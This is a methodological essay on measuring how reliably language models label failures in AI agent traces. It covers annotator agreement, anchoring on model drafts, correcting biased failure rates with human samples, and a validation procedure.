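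The estimate assumes that Opus performs similarly on both sets of traces. It may have done better on Jin and colleagues' traces, because their software records more of the information missing from Who&When's logs. But 28% is the minimum under these assumptions, because it treats every match with a human label as coming from a unanimous run. A team could check the estimate by having people label a random sample of the unanimous runs without seeing the votes.

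The voted labels contain useful information. Jin and colleagues used them to train a program that ranks steps by how likely they are to have caused the failure. The top-ranked step matched the human label in 45% of Who&When's Captain-Agent logs and 33% of its Magentic-One logs, the best result among the methods they compared. But a program can learn from a large set of labels even if many are wrong, so this does not show that any particular unanimous label is right.

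### What a kappa between two models can leave out

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,821 agent runs. For each failure, the models gave a range of steps and a category. They rated the failure "core" if it directly caused the run to fail or prevented a significant gain in score, and "marginal" if it had little effect on the outcome.

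The kappa for categories covers only failures that both models rated as core and placed in about the same part of the trace. Two ranges matched if they shared at least half of the steps they covered together. Steps 10–19 and 10–29 would just qualify, since they share 10 of 20 steps. The location score below is an F1 score for these matches.

| Task | Failure categories | Location F1 | Category kappa |
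|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventure games | 6 | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| Simulated household tasks | 9 | 0.732 | 0.403 |
| Grid navigation | 9 | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| Simulated science experiments | 15 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| Web shopping | 7 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 0.533 | 0.433 |

In grid navigation, an F1 of 0.525 means that only about half of the core failures the two models marked had a match in the other model's list. The kappa of 0.230 covers only the matched failures, so it leaves out any that one model missed completely. If chance agreement on the category were 30%, the models would have chosen the same category for 46% of the matched failures, and agreed on both location and category for about 24% of all the core failures they marked. The same calculation gives about 53% for web shopping.

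*BenchTrace* attributes the low kappas for text games and grid navigation to more complex sets of categories. The number of categories does not support this explanation, because the science experiments had 15 categories and a much higher kappa than either. Some categories may have been harder to tell apart, but the kappas alone cannot show which ones.

The two models also started from the same draft. A program had made it by applying fixed rules to each run, such as flagging a loop when an agent repeated an action in the same room without making progress. Both models were told to correct the draft, delete false labels and add missing ones. If both left a label alone, it counted as agreement between them, although a rule had chosen it. A separate kappa for failures that were not in the draft would show how much of the agreement came from the models.

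A human expert then resolved the models' disagreements about core failures. Like the voting in *ReCast*, this can correct mistakes that only one model makes, but the expert has no reason to look at cases where both models make the same mistake.

*BenchTrace* also tested its automatic scoring against labels that a model and a person agreed on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person separately judged 180 cases for whether an agent had avoided repeating an earlier failure. They agreed on 132, and the automatic rule matched their judgment on 108 of those, for a reported accuracy of 81.8%.

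The 81.8% figure leaves out the 48 cases that were hardest to judge, where the person and Claude disagreed. Because the rule answers yes or no, it must have matched one of them and contradicted the other in each of these cases. Over all 180 cases, its agreement with the two therefore averaged 73%, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. The rule does about as well as a second annotator, but the 81.8% overstates its performance on an ordinary sample.

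*Annotrace* reports much higher agreement between two models, at 91% with a kappa of 0.82, but the test was very small. Huang and colleagues had the models label six runs in which several agents worked together to answer questions. The models agreed on 20 of 22 answers, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. The paper does not name the models, so a reader cannot tell whether they came from the same developer. It also does not state the question they answered, so a reader cannot tell how difficult the decision was, although elsewhere it gives the example "Was this step correct?" with the choices yes, no and irrelevant.

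### When people start from a model's draft

When annotators start from a model's draft, a human still decides the final label, but two annotators can become less independent of each other. Both may accept a label that neither would have chosen without it, because people tend to stay close to a suggested answer, which is called anchoring.

*Failure as a Process* covers 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two human annotators then reviewed each complete trace, checked the evidence and finalized every label. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.83 for the cause of the decisive error, which they chose from nine options.

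They also marked where the decisive error occurred, where the agent passed the point after which it never recovered, and where trouble first became visible. Weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for all three locations. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so choices of step 7 and step 8 could count as close agreement. It does not show how often annotators chose exactly the same step.

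A published example shows how a draft could influence which cause a reviewer chooses. An agent tried to create a folder using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. *Failure as a Process* classifies this as a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an unverified assumption. The codebook also has a category for misinterpreting command output or an error message, which fits just as well. A reviewer could check the evidence for either label and find it accurate.

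Anchoring can raise kappa substantially in cases like this. Suppose two people working without a draft would choose the same cause 70% of the time, and each would match the model's draft equally often. Chance agreement is 20%, close to what the published frequencies of the nine causes imply, so kappa is 0.63. Now suppose that both see the draft and that each accepts it without much scrutiny in 80% of traces, independently of the other:

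- Both accept it in 64% of traces and always agree.
- Only one accepts it in 32% of traces, and they agree in 70% of those.
- Neither accepts it uncritically in 4% of traces, and they again agree in 70% of those.

Total agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.87, although neither person has become better at identifying causes. There is no evidence that the annotators in *Failure as a Process* were this careless, and careful review could also produce its kappa of 0.83. But every annotator saw a draft, and the paper does not report how often they changed it, so we can't tell from the kappa whether they agreed because they reviewed carefully or because they deferred to the draft.

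### How often do the final labels match the drafts?

Qi and colleagues built a dataset of 400 failed airline and retail customer-service runs and 86 failed coding runs. For each run, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed a step as the cause of the failure. Three people then saw all three proposals, the task's requirements and details of what had failed, and each chose a step. The final label was the step that at least two of them chose.

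| Decision | Service runs: Fleiss' kappa | Service runs: pairs that agree | Coding runs: Fleiss' kappa | Coding runs: pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Phase, such as planning or reasoning | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| What the error contradicted | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

The last decision was whether the error contradicted the task, something earlier in the trace, or another part of the same step. Although there were only three main options, people agreed on this much less often than on which step was critical in a service run.

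The coding results also leave out the hardest traces. Annotators labeled 110 coding runs, but the researchers removed 24 in which no two people chose the same step. Including those runs would lower pairwise agreement on the critical step from 67% to about 52%. The exclusion makes the coding labels look more reproducible than they were, though it is unrelated to the drafts.

Qi and colleagues looked for anchoring by comparing each model's proposal with the final label. They also tested the models later without details of what had failed, and the annotators never saw those answers.

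| Model | Service runs: draft matches | Service runs: later test | Coding runs: draft matches | Coding runs: later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 10.5% |

Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the final labels. That rules out wholesale copying from one model, but people could have followed different drafts on different traces. The final label matched at least one draft somewhere between 77% and 100% of the time on the service runs, and between 56% and 100% on the coding runs. The match rates for individual models cannot narrow these ranges. A match also does not prove anchoring, because the model may have been right.

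The drop in the later test is also ambiguous. The models had less information, which would make them less accurate. The annotators also had no chance to adopt the new answers, which would weaken any effect of anchoring on the match rate.

If the final labels had absorbed the three drafting models' particular mistakes, those models should have had an advantage in the later test. They averaged 46% on the service runs and 15% on the coding runs, compared with 45% and 13% for four models that had not written drafts. The drafting models were also about one point ahead on average across five sets of traces that they had not helped label. These results give some reassurance because they show little sign of a special advantage, although a model may make different mistakes when it has less information.

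The same data could be used to measure shared errors on traces directly. If the three models' drafts missed the final label independently, all three would be wrong in about 15 of the 400 service runs and 13 of the 86 coding runs. A much higher count would show that the same traces are difficult for all three models. If the wrong drafts also named the same step, that would show a shared bias. Anchoring could hide some of these errors, because the final label might come from a mistaken draft. Labels from people who had not seen the drafts would therefore be a better reference.

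### Accepting a label is easier than choosing one

Anchoring is a greater concern if reviewers can only accept or reject a draft. Suppose a model proposes 100 labels, 20 of which are wrong, and misses 30 real failures. Two reviewers each reject five of the wrong labels, including three that both reject. They agree on 96 of the 100 labels, and their kappa is 0.58, as in the earlier example of a rare category.

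Thirteen wrong labels remain if either reviewer can remove a label, and 17 remain if both have to reject it. All 30 missed failures stay unlabeled, because the reviewers never had to look for them. Like the 92.6% in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, the 96% measures agreement about the model's labels, not how often two people would produce the same labels from the trace.

An outside reference can make reviewers less dependent on the draft. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in microservice applications, which are made of many small programs that call one another. The faults in their main benchmark were introduced deliberately, so they knew which program was faulty. They also reconstructed the path by which each fault spread and checked it by hand.

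In one run, the agent reached the faulty program at steps 37 to 40 but did not inspect its performance data. It then returned to a program that showed the symptom and blamed that program instead. A reviewer with the known path can see that the diagnosis is wrong, regardless of a model's draft. The path is less helpful for choosing the failure category, because Lu and colleagues attribute failures to omitted evidence, misinterpreted evidence and unsupported reasoning, and this agent both omitted evidence and reached an unsupported conclusion.

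### What drafts are good for

Despite these problems, drafts can make it practical to label far more traces. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that rate, two people each labeling all 1,184 failures in *Failure as a Process* from scratch would spend about 1,400 hours in total. Its traces may be quicker to read than TRAIL's, but labeling them would still take considerable time. By comparison, the *Annotrace* tool uses a model to annotate a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call.

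Drafts can also draw attention to failures that people overlook, such as the repetition that Luan and colleagues' annotators apparently missed. If a draft points to three identical calls, the reviewer doesn't have to find them in a long trace.

Cited evidence makes checking faster, but it directs the reviewer to the steps the model selected. In the website example, if a draft accurately quotes the error message at step 23, a reviewer who checks only that quotation will not discover that the agent went wrong at step 2.

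### Testing whether drafts help or mislead

A randomized experiment could measure how much drafts help annotators and how much they mislead them. For each trace, researchers would randomly assign some annotators to see the draft and others to work without it, and give both groups the same codebook, trace and details of the failure. Drafts can raise agreement by improving judgment or by anchoring annotators, so the researchers would also need traces with known answers. They could then compare the two groups' accuracy separately on traces where the draft is correct and traces where it is wrong.

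The following results are invented. The model's draft is correct for 120 traces and wrong for 80.

| | Draft correct: people right | Draft wrong: people right | All 200 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators without drafts | 84 (70%) | 40 (50%) | 124 (62%) |
| Annotators with drafts | 108 (90%) | 28 (35%) | 136 (68%) |

The model's drafts raise overall accuracy from 62% to 68%, but they make people less accurate when the model is wrong. A team might accept that trade-off, but agreement between annotators who saw the same draft would still not be independent confirmation.

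The easiest way to get known answers is to insert errors deliberately. Who&When Pro, one of the datasets Jin and colleagues used to test their program, was built by inserting an error at a chosen step in successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Its text traces average about six steps, and an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one, so the results might not apply to long traces from ordinary failures.

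The experiment would take roughly 500 hours of labeling. Each group would need about 170 labels on traces with wrong drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 35% in the invented example. If 40% of drafts are wrong, that means about 850 labels in total, at 35 minutes each.

A team without the resources for this could give annotators of the same trace drafts from different models. If these annotators agree less often than annotators who share a draft, the shared draft accounts for some of the agreement in the second group. The team could also ask annotators to label a random sample of traces before seeing the draft. These initial labels would give an independent measure of agreement between people, and the team could then count how often annotators changed their labels after seeing the draft. For each change, the annotator could record whether the draft included an event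 they had missed or only a different name for one they had already seen.

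## When is model labeling accurate enough to count failures at scale?

Researchers use models to label collections of traces that are too large for people to check in full. Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label all 1,642 traces in their dataset, MAST-Data. This cost nearly $2,900, or about $1.75 per trace. The average for each of the seven agent systems ranged from $0.37 per trace for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus, depending largely on trace length. TRAIL's annotators typically took 35 minutes per trace, and at that pace one person would need more than 950 hours to label MAST-Data.

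Researchers draw conclusions about agents from such labels. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose outages in computer systems. Failed traces averaged 2.6 failure categories for agents running on Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, and the article recommends different repairs for each model. It does not identify the annotator or report a human check, error rate or cost.

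In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a separate instance of the language model Claude read each of 96 traces in full and filled in a 38-field record, including where the error began and whether anything in the trace contradicted it. In 72% of the 95 runs that ended in failure, the model found contradicting evidence before the failure.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human agreement figure. Instead, they compared the step where the model marked the start of the error with the decisive step that people had marked in 88 Who&When logs. The two steps were at most one apart in 52 logs (59%). They can differ even when both are marked correctly, because an error can enter an agent's plan well before the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The comparison also doesn't test the labels behind the 72%, which were made for a different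 question.

### How labeling errors change a failure rate

A model's reported failure rate includes both the real failures it finds and the traces it wrongly marks as failures. Let p be the true share of traces with the failure. Sensitivity (recall) is the share of affected traces the model marks, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaffected traces it marks.

reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

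The counts reconstructed earlier for MAST's annotator give a sensitivity of 0.77 and a false-positive rate of 24/844, or 0.0284. For a failure in 1% of traces:

reported rate = 0.01 × 0.77 + 0.99 × 0.0284 ≈ 0.036

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of the model's marks that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 79% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 41% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 25% |
| 40% | 32.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 62.2% | 1% |

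In a collection of 1,642 traces, a failure that occurs in 1% of them would affect about 16. The model would find 13 of those and also wrongly mark 46 unaffected traces. It overcounts failures that occur in fewer than about 11% of traces and undercounts more common ones. At about 11%, the missed failures and false marks cancel out, so the count is right, but 23% of the marks are still false.

Labeling more traces does not remove this bias. With 1,642 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval around the reported 3.6% runs from 2.7% to 4.5%, which excludes the true 1%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) used several real tasks to test intervals computed as if a model's predictions were the truth, and the intervals missed the true value every time.

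The two error rates used here are also averages over all of MAST's categories, and some of Cemri and colleagues' results show that they cannot hold for every category. When Cemri and colleagues used o1 to label failures in 400 traces from ChatDev and MetaGPT running on two open-source models, o1 marked information withholding in only two traces. A false-positive rate of 0.0284 would produce about 11 false marks even if the failure never occurred, so the rate for this category must be much lower.

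The count for step repetition is also inconsistent with the annotator's average sensitivity of 0.77. The annotator marked repetition in 97 of the 100 ChatDev traces that used the CodeLlama model, but at that sensitivity it would mark only about 77 even if every trace contained repetition. Either its sensitivity to repetition is much higher than average, or it marks repetition in these traces almost regardless of whether it is there.

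### Correcting the rate with known errors

A team that knows the two error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. In the example with a true rate of 1%, the correction gives (0.0358 − 0.0284) / (0.77 − 0.0284) ≈ 0.01.

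The correction can give impossible results when the error rates are wrong. With MAST's pooled rates, the 97 marks for repetition give an estimated failure rate of 127%, and the two marks for information withholding give −3.2%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the reported rate is below the false-positive rate.

Error rates for the right category are still estimates from a limited sample. Suppose people label 200 random traces to measure them, and two traces contain the rare failure. On average, the model would falsely mark between five and six of the other 198, but the number could easily be three or eight by chance. The corrected rate would be 2.7% with three false marks and below zero with eight. For a failure this rare, the correction has about five times the variance of counting failures in the 200 human-labeled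 traces, so the team would do better to ignore the model's labels.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a model marks 50% of affected traces and 40% of unaffected ones, the correction's denominator is 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the model must at least do better than random guessing.

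A reported rate of zero is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch of conversations in which the model annotator flagged nothing. Reweighting cannot recover the true rate from that result, because an annotator that cannot recognize failures would also flag nothing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the correction more carefully than most papers. A model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and the researchers estimated its sensitivity as 61/70 and its false-positive rate as 3/94. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling both the reviewed papers and the two error rates. But a false-positive rate based on three errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so if the model labels 5% of pairs similar, most of those labels could be correct or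 all of them could be false positives. The study also sets negative estimates to zero, and a zero produced this way is not evidence that similar pairs are absent.

### Combining model labels with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample of traces, and the model labels the whole collection. The researcher then measures how far the model's rate is from the human rate in the sample and adjusts the model's rate in the remaining traces by the same amount:

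estimate = model's rate in the rest + (human rate in the sample − model's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,642 traces for a common failure:

| | People mark it | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks it | 62 | 4 | 66 |
| Model does not | 18 | 116 | 134 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

People find the failure in 40% of the sample and the model finds it in 33%, so the model's rate is seven points too low. In the other 1,442 traces, the model finds the failure in 469, or 32.5%. Adding the seven points gives an estimated failure rate of 39.5% for those traces.

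This works even if the model is badly biased. Because the sample is random, the model's failure rate should be about the same in the sample as in the rest of the collection, so the model's two rates cancel on average and leave the human rate. The model's labels indicate whether the sample happened to have a higher or lower failure rate than the rest, which reduces the 95% margin of error from ±6.8 percentage points with human labels alone to ±5.1.

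A refined version controls how much weight the model gets:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the rest − model's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best value in this example is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 39.7% with a margin of ±4.7 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 420 traces to get the same precision. The model's labels therefore spare people from labeling roughly 220 traces, or almost 130 hours of work at 35 minutes each.

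*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that model labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. With MAST's pooled error rates, R² is 0.60 for a failure that occurs in 40% of traces but only 0.16 for one that occurs in 1%. The same model annotator therefore greatly reduces the human labeling needed to estimate how often common failures occur, but helps little with rare ones.

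The following margins assume 200 human-labeled traces, a very large number of model-labeled traces, and the pooled error rates. The margins for the rare failure are rough because the human sample would contain only about two cases of it.

| True rate | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen correction | Prediction-powered inference, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ±6.8 points | ±5.5 points | ±4.3 points |
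| 1% | ±1.4 points | ±3.2 points | ±1.3 points |

### Choosing which traces people label

Random sampling uses human time poorly when a failure is rare, because people spend most of it reading unaffected traces. Design-based supervised learning, a method from computational social science, lets researchers select some traces with a higher probability than others, as long as they set and record the probabilities. If people have labeled a trace, its corrected label is:

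corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of selection

Traces that nobody checked keep the model's label. When people find an error in a checked trace's label, the method divides the correction by the trace's probability of selection to make up for the unchecked traces. An error in a trace that had a 10% chance of selection therefore counts ten times. The estimated failure rate is the average of the resulting values over the whole collection.

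Suppose the failure truly occurs in 1% of 1,642 traces, and the model marks 59 of them. People check all 59 and a random 200 of the 1,583 unmarked traces, so each unmarked trace has a 12.6% chance of being checked. They confirm 13 of the marked traces and find one failure that the model missed.

1. Each marked trace had a 100% chance of selection, so its corrected label is simply the human label. These labels add up to 13.
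2. The missed failure gets a corrected label of 0 + 1/0.126 ≈ 7.9.
3. Every other trace has a corrected label of 0.
4. The estimated rate is (13 + 7.9)/1,642 ≈ 1.3%.

If people had found no missed failures, the estimate would have been 0.8%. Either result is much closer to the truth than the model's 3.6%. The margin of error is about ±0.6 points, compared with ±1.1 if people had labeled 259 traces chosen at random. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether one agent has a failure more often than others after accounting for task difficulty.

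All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they estimate how often people would have marked the failure. In Luan and colleagues' study, a correction based on the three initial annotators' labels would reproduce their 21% rate for repetition rather than the final 54%.

### Why comparisons between agents can fail

When the same model labels every agent, its labeling errors cancel out only if it makes them at the same rates for each agent.

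Suppose agent A fails in a particular way in 30% of its runs and agent B in 40%. A's traces are short, and the labeling model finds 90% of these failures. B's traces are long, and the model finds only 50%. With a false-positive rate of 0.0284 for both, the model reports failure rates of 29.0% for A and 21.7% for B. B appears to fail less often than A, and labeling more traces would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

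Models may locate failures less accurately in longer traces. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with human labels, the model placed the start of the failure within one step of the decisive step in 66% of the short Captain-Agent runs but only 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The two systems differ in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

An agent's writing style could have a similar effect. To mark MAST's "reasoning-action mismatch", an annotator compares the agent's written reasoning with its actions, so an agent that writes down little reasoning gives the annotator less to compare. Sebin and colleagues found this failure in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 31% of Gemini-3-Flash's. The difference may be because GPT-OSS-120B contradicts its reasoning more often, or because its traces contain more reasoning to check.

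A rough calculation suggests that labeling errors alone could explain a small difference between models on ITBench but are much less likely to explain a large one. Kimi-K2 averages 4.7 failure categories per failed trace, and GPT-OSS-120B averages 5.3. Suppose the annotator had MAST's pooled error rates on Kimi-K2's traces and the same sensitivity on GPT-OSS-120B's. If its false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 10% on GPT-OSS-120B's traces, that alone would explain the difference. Explaining the difference between Gemini-3-Flash's 2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B's 5.3 in the same way would take a false-positive rate of about 27%.

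The choice of annotator can also affect the comparison. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same final answers, reference answers and failure definitions. In one case, an agent system replied that its tools could not find the requested information. GPT-OSS-120B labeled this reply an empty prediction, while Gemini-2.5-Flash labeled it a wrong fact or entity.

That disagreement could change the study's conclusions about agents. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite often failed by returning nothing, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give wrong facts. An annotator that counts refusals as wrong facts could hide part of this difference. Ma and colleagues also report that about 75% of failures were "silent", meaning the answer was plausible but unusable. The published shares add up to that total only if empty predictions are excluded, so reclassifying refusals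 as wrong facts would raise the silent share.

Ma and colleagues also found that annotators working from the answer alone cannot reliably identify timeouts and crashes. In one kind of failure, an agent system repeats a correct answer in an endless review loop. An annotator without information about the execution may label that run a success.

### A small human check of a large comparison

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) studied when a cheaper model should consult a stronger one. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the advisor in the experiment, label more than 1,600 failed runs with MAST. To check for bias, they labeled 40 runs by hand and compared their primary categories with Gemini's.

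| Condition | Same primary category |
|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 10 of 10 |
| Advice at every opportunity | 10 of 10 |
| Stronger model alone | 8 of 10 |
| Advice timed by a learned policy | 7 of 10 |
| Total | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |

The 95% interval for the overall match rate runs from about 74% to 95%. With ten runs per condition, the difference between ten matches and seven could easily be chance. But the check was too small to rule out worse labeling under the learned policy, the condition the paper's main claims are about.

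On coding tasks, verification failure was the primary category in 34% of failed runs under the learned policy, compared with 86% for the cheaper model alone. If 30% of the labels on the policy's failed runs were wrong and all of them should have been verification failures, the policy's share would rise to 64%. That is still well below 86%, so this comparison is fairly robust. The share was 68% when advice came at random times. The comparison between the policy and random timing is less secure, and Sowietzki and colleagues did not check any labels from the random condition.

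A better design would include a separate human-labeled sample for every agent or condition. A team that reuses one set of error rates assumes the annotator performs equally well on each, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. With 200 human-labeled traces per agent and the ±4.7-point margin from the earlier example, the margin on the difference between two agents would be about ±6.6 points.

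Rankings built from published labels need checking for simpler mistakes too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* turns the labels for 1,242 traces into scores for nine combinations of agent system and model. The key describes a 1 as "correct", but in these labels a 1 means a failure is present. AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus, with 30 traces each, all score 0.0881. ChatDev and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, with 130 each, both score 0.1544. These matches would be unlikely if the scores measured failure rates.

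### What each use requires

| Use | What the labels must do | What people need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding examples to read | Contain more real cases than a random selection | The traces the model marks |
| Estimating a failure rate | Correlate with human labels for that category | A random sample, or one with known selection probabilities |
| Ranking agents | Support a separate estimate for each agent | A sample from every agent |
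| Choosing a repair | Identify a cause that the repair would address | The marked traces, and task success after the repair |

Finding examples of a failure is the least demanding use of model labels. In the example with a 1% failure rate, about four in five marked traces are false alarms, but a developer has to read only 59 marked traces to find 13 real cases, compared with about 1,300 traces chosen at random. These 13 may not be typical, because the model may miss less obvious cases.

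Some failures can be counted with a text search instead of a model. In some Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the system, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues searched the logs for the error message and found this crash in 26 of 58 runs. A text search gives the same result each time, and anyone can check it against the logs.

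Choosing a fix is harder than estimating a failure rate, because one failure category can cover several causes. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST's "incorrect verification" label to 44 runs. According to their annotator, 16 of these began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A new verification step might catch a fabricated fact but approve a correct solution to the wrong task.

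A common failure also isn't necessarily worth repairing. Sebin and colleagues found step repetition in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and checking the same measurement several times can be sensible. They describe incorrect verification as fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another.

The most direct test of a repair is whether the agent completes more tasks. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's prompts, it went from solving 8 of 32 programming tasks to 11, and a change to how its agents worked together raised this to 13. They also had o1 label traces from before and after the repairs, and it found fewer failures afterward. That is weaker evidence, because a repair changes what the agents write and may change o1's error rates. Even if the error rates stay constant, the labels understate some improvements. If a repair reduced a failure from 4% of traces to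 2%, the labels would show a drop from 5.8% to 4.3%.

### A validation procedure

1. **Fix what is under test.** Record the codebook, the prompt and the exact model version. List the categories and agents that the study will make claims about.
2. **Draw a random sample from each agent.** For common failures, 200 traces per agent is a reasonable start. At 35 minutes each, that is about 117 hours for one annotator.
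3. **Label the sample without the model's help.** At least two people should label some of the same traces, so that the team can measure human agreement. A second model can't replace them, because models often make the same mistakes.
4. **Count the errors in each category.** Publish the four combinations of human and model labels for every category and agent. A pass on the alternative annotator test does not supply these counts.
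5. **Add targeted samples for rare failures.** Check the traces that the model marked and a random selection of those it did not, and record the selection probabilities.
6. **Estimate the failure rates with the human labels included.** Calculate the confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 0.77 to within ten percentage points takes about 68 traces that contain the failure, and measuring a false-positive rate of 2.8% to within two points takes about 265 traces that don't. When the failure is rare, the traces that contain it are harder to collect.

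| True failure rate | Random traces needed for 68 cases |
|---|---|
| 40% | 170 |
| 10% | 680 |
| 1% | 6,800 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the composition of the human-labeled sample to narrow the confidence interval. Which error rate needs more attention depends on how common the failure is. With the pooled rates and a random sample, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for 94% of the variance that the human sample adds to the Rogan–Gladen estimate for a 1% failure. For a 40% failure, uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for 81%. Finding no false positives in 100 unaffected traces is not enough for a rare failure, because the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

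The team has to check the annotator again whenever something changes, but not every change requires new human labels. If the model or prompt changes, the team can run the new annotator on traces that people have already labeled. Running it on 200 traces would cost about $360 at MAST-Data's average rate. If the team used those traces to write the new prompt, it needs people to label new ones. If a category's definition changes, people must relabel the traces for that category.

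A new version of the agent always requires new human labels, because it produces different traces. In 200 traces with a 40% failure rate, about 80 contain the failure. If the annotator's sensitivity fell from 77% on the old version's traces to 60% on the new version's, comparing two samples of this size would miss the drop about a third of the time.
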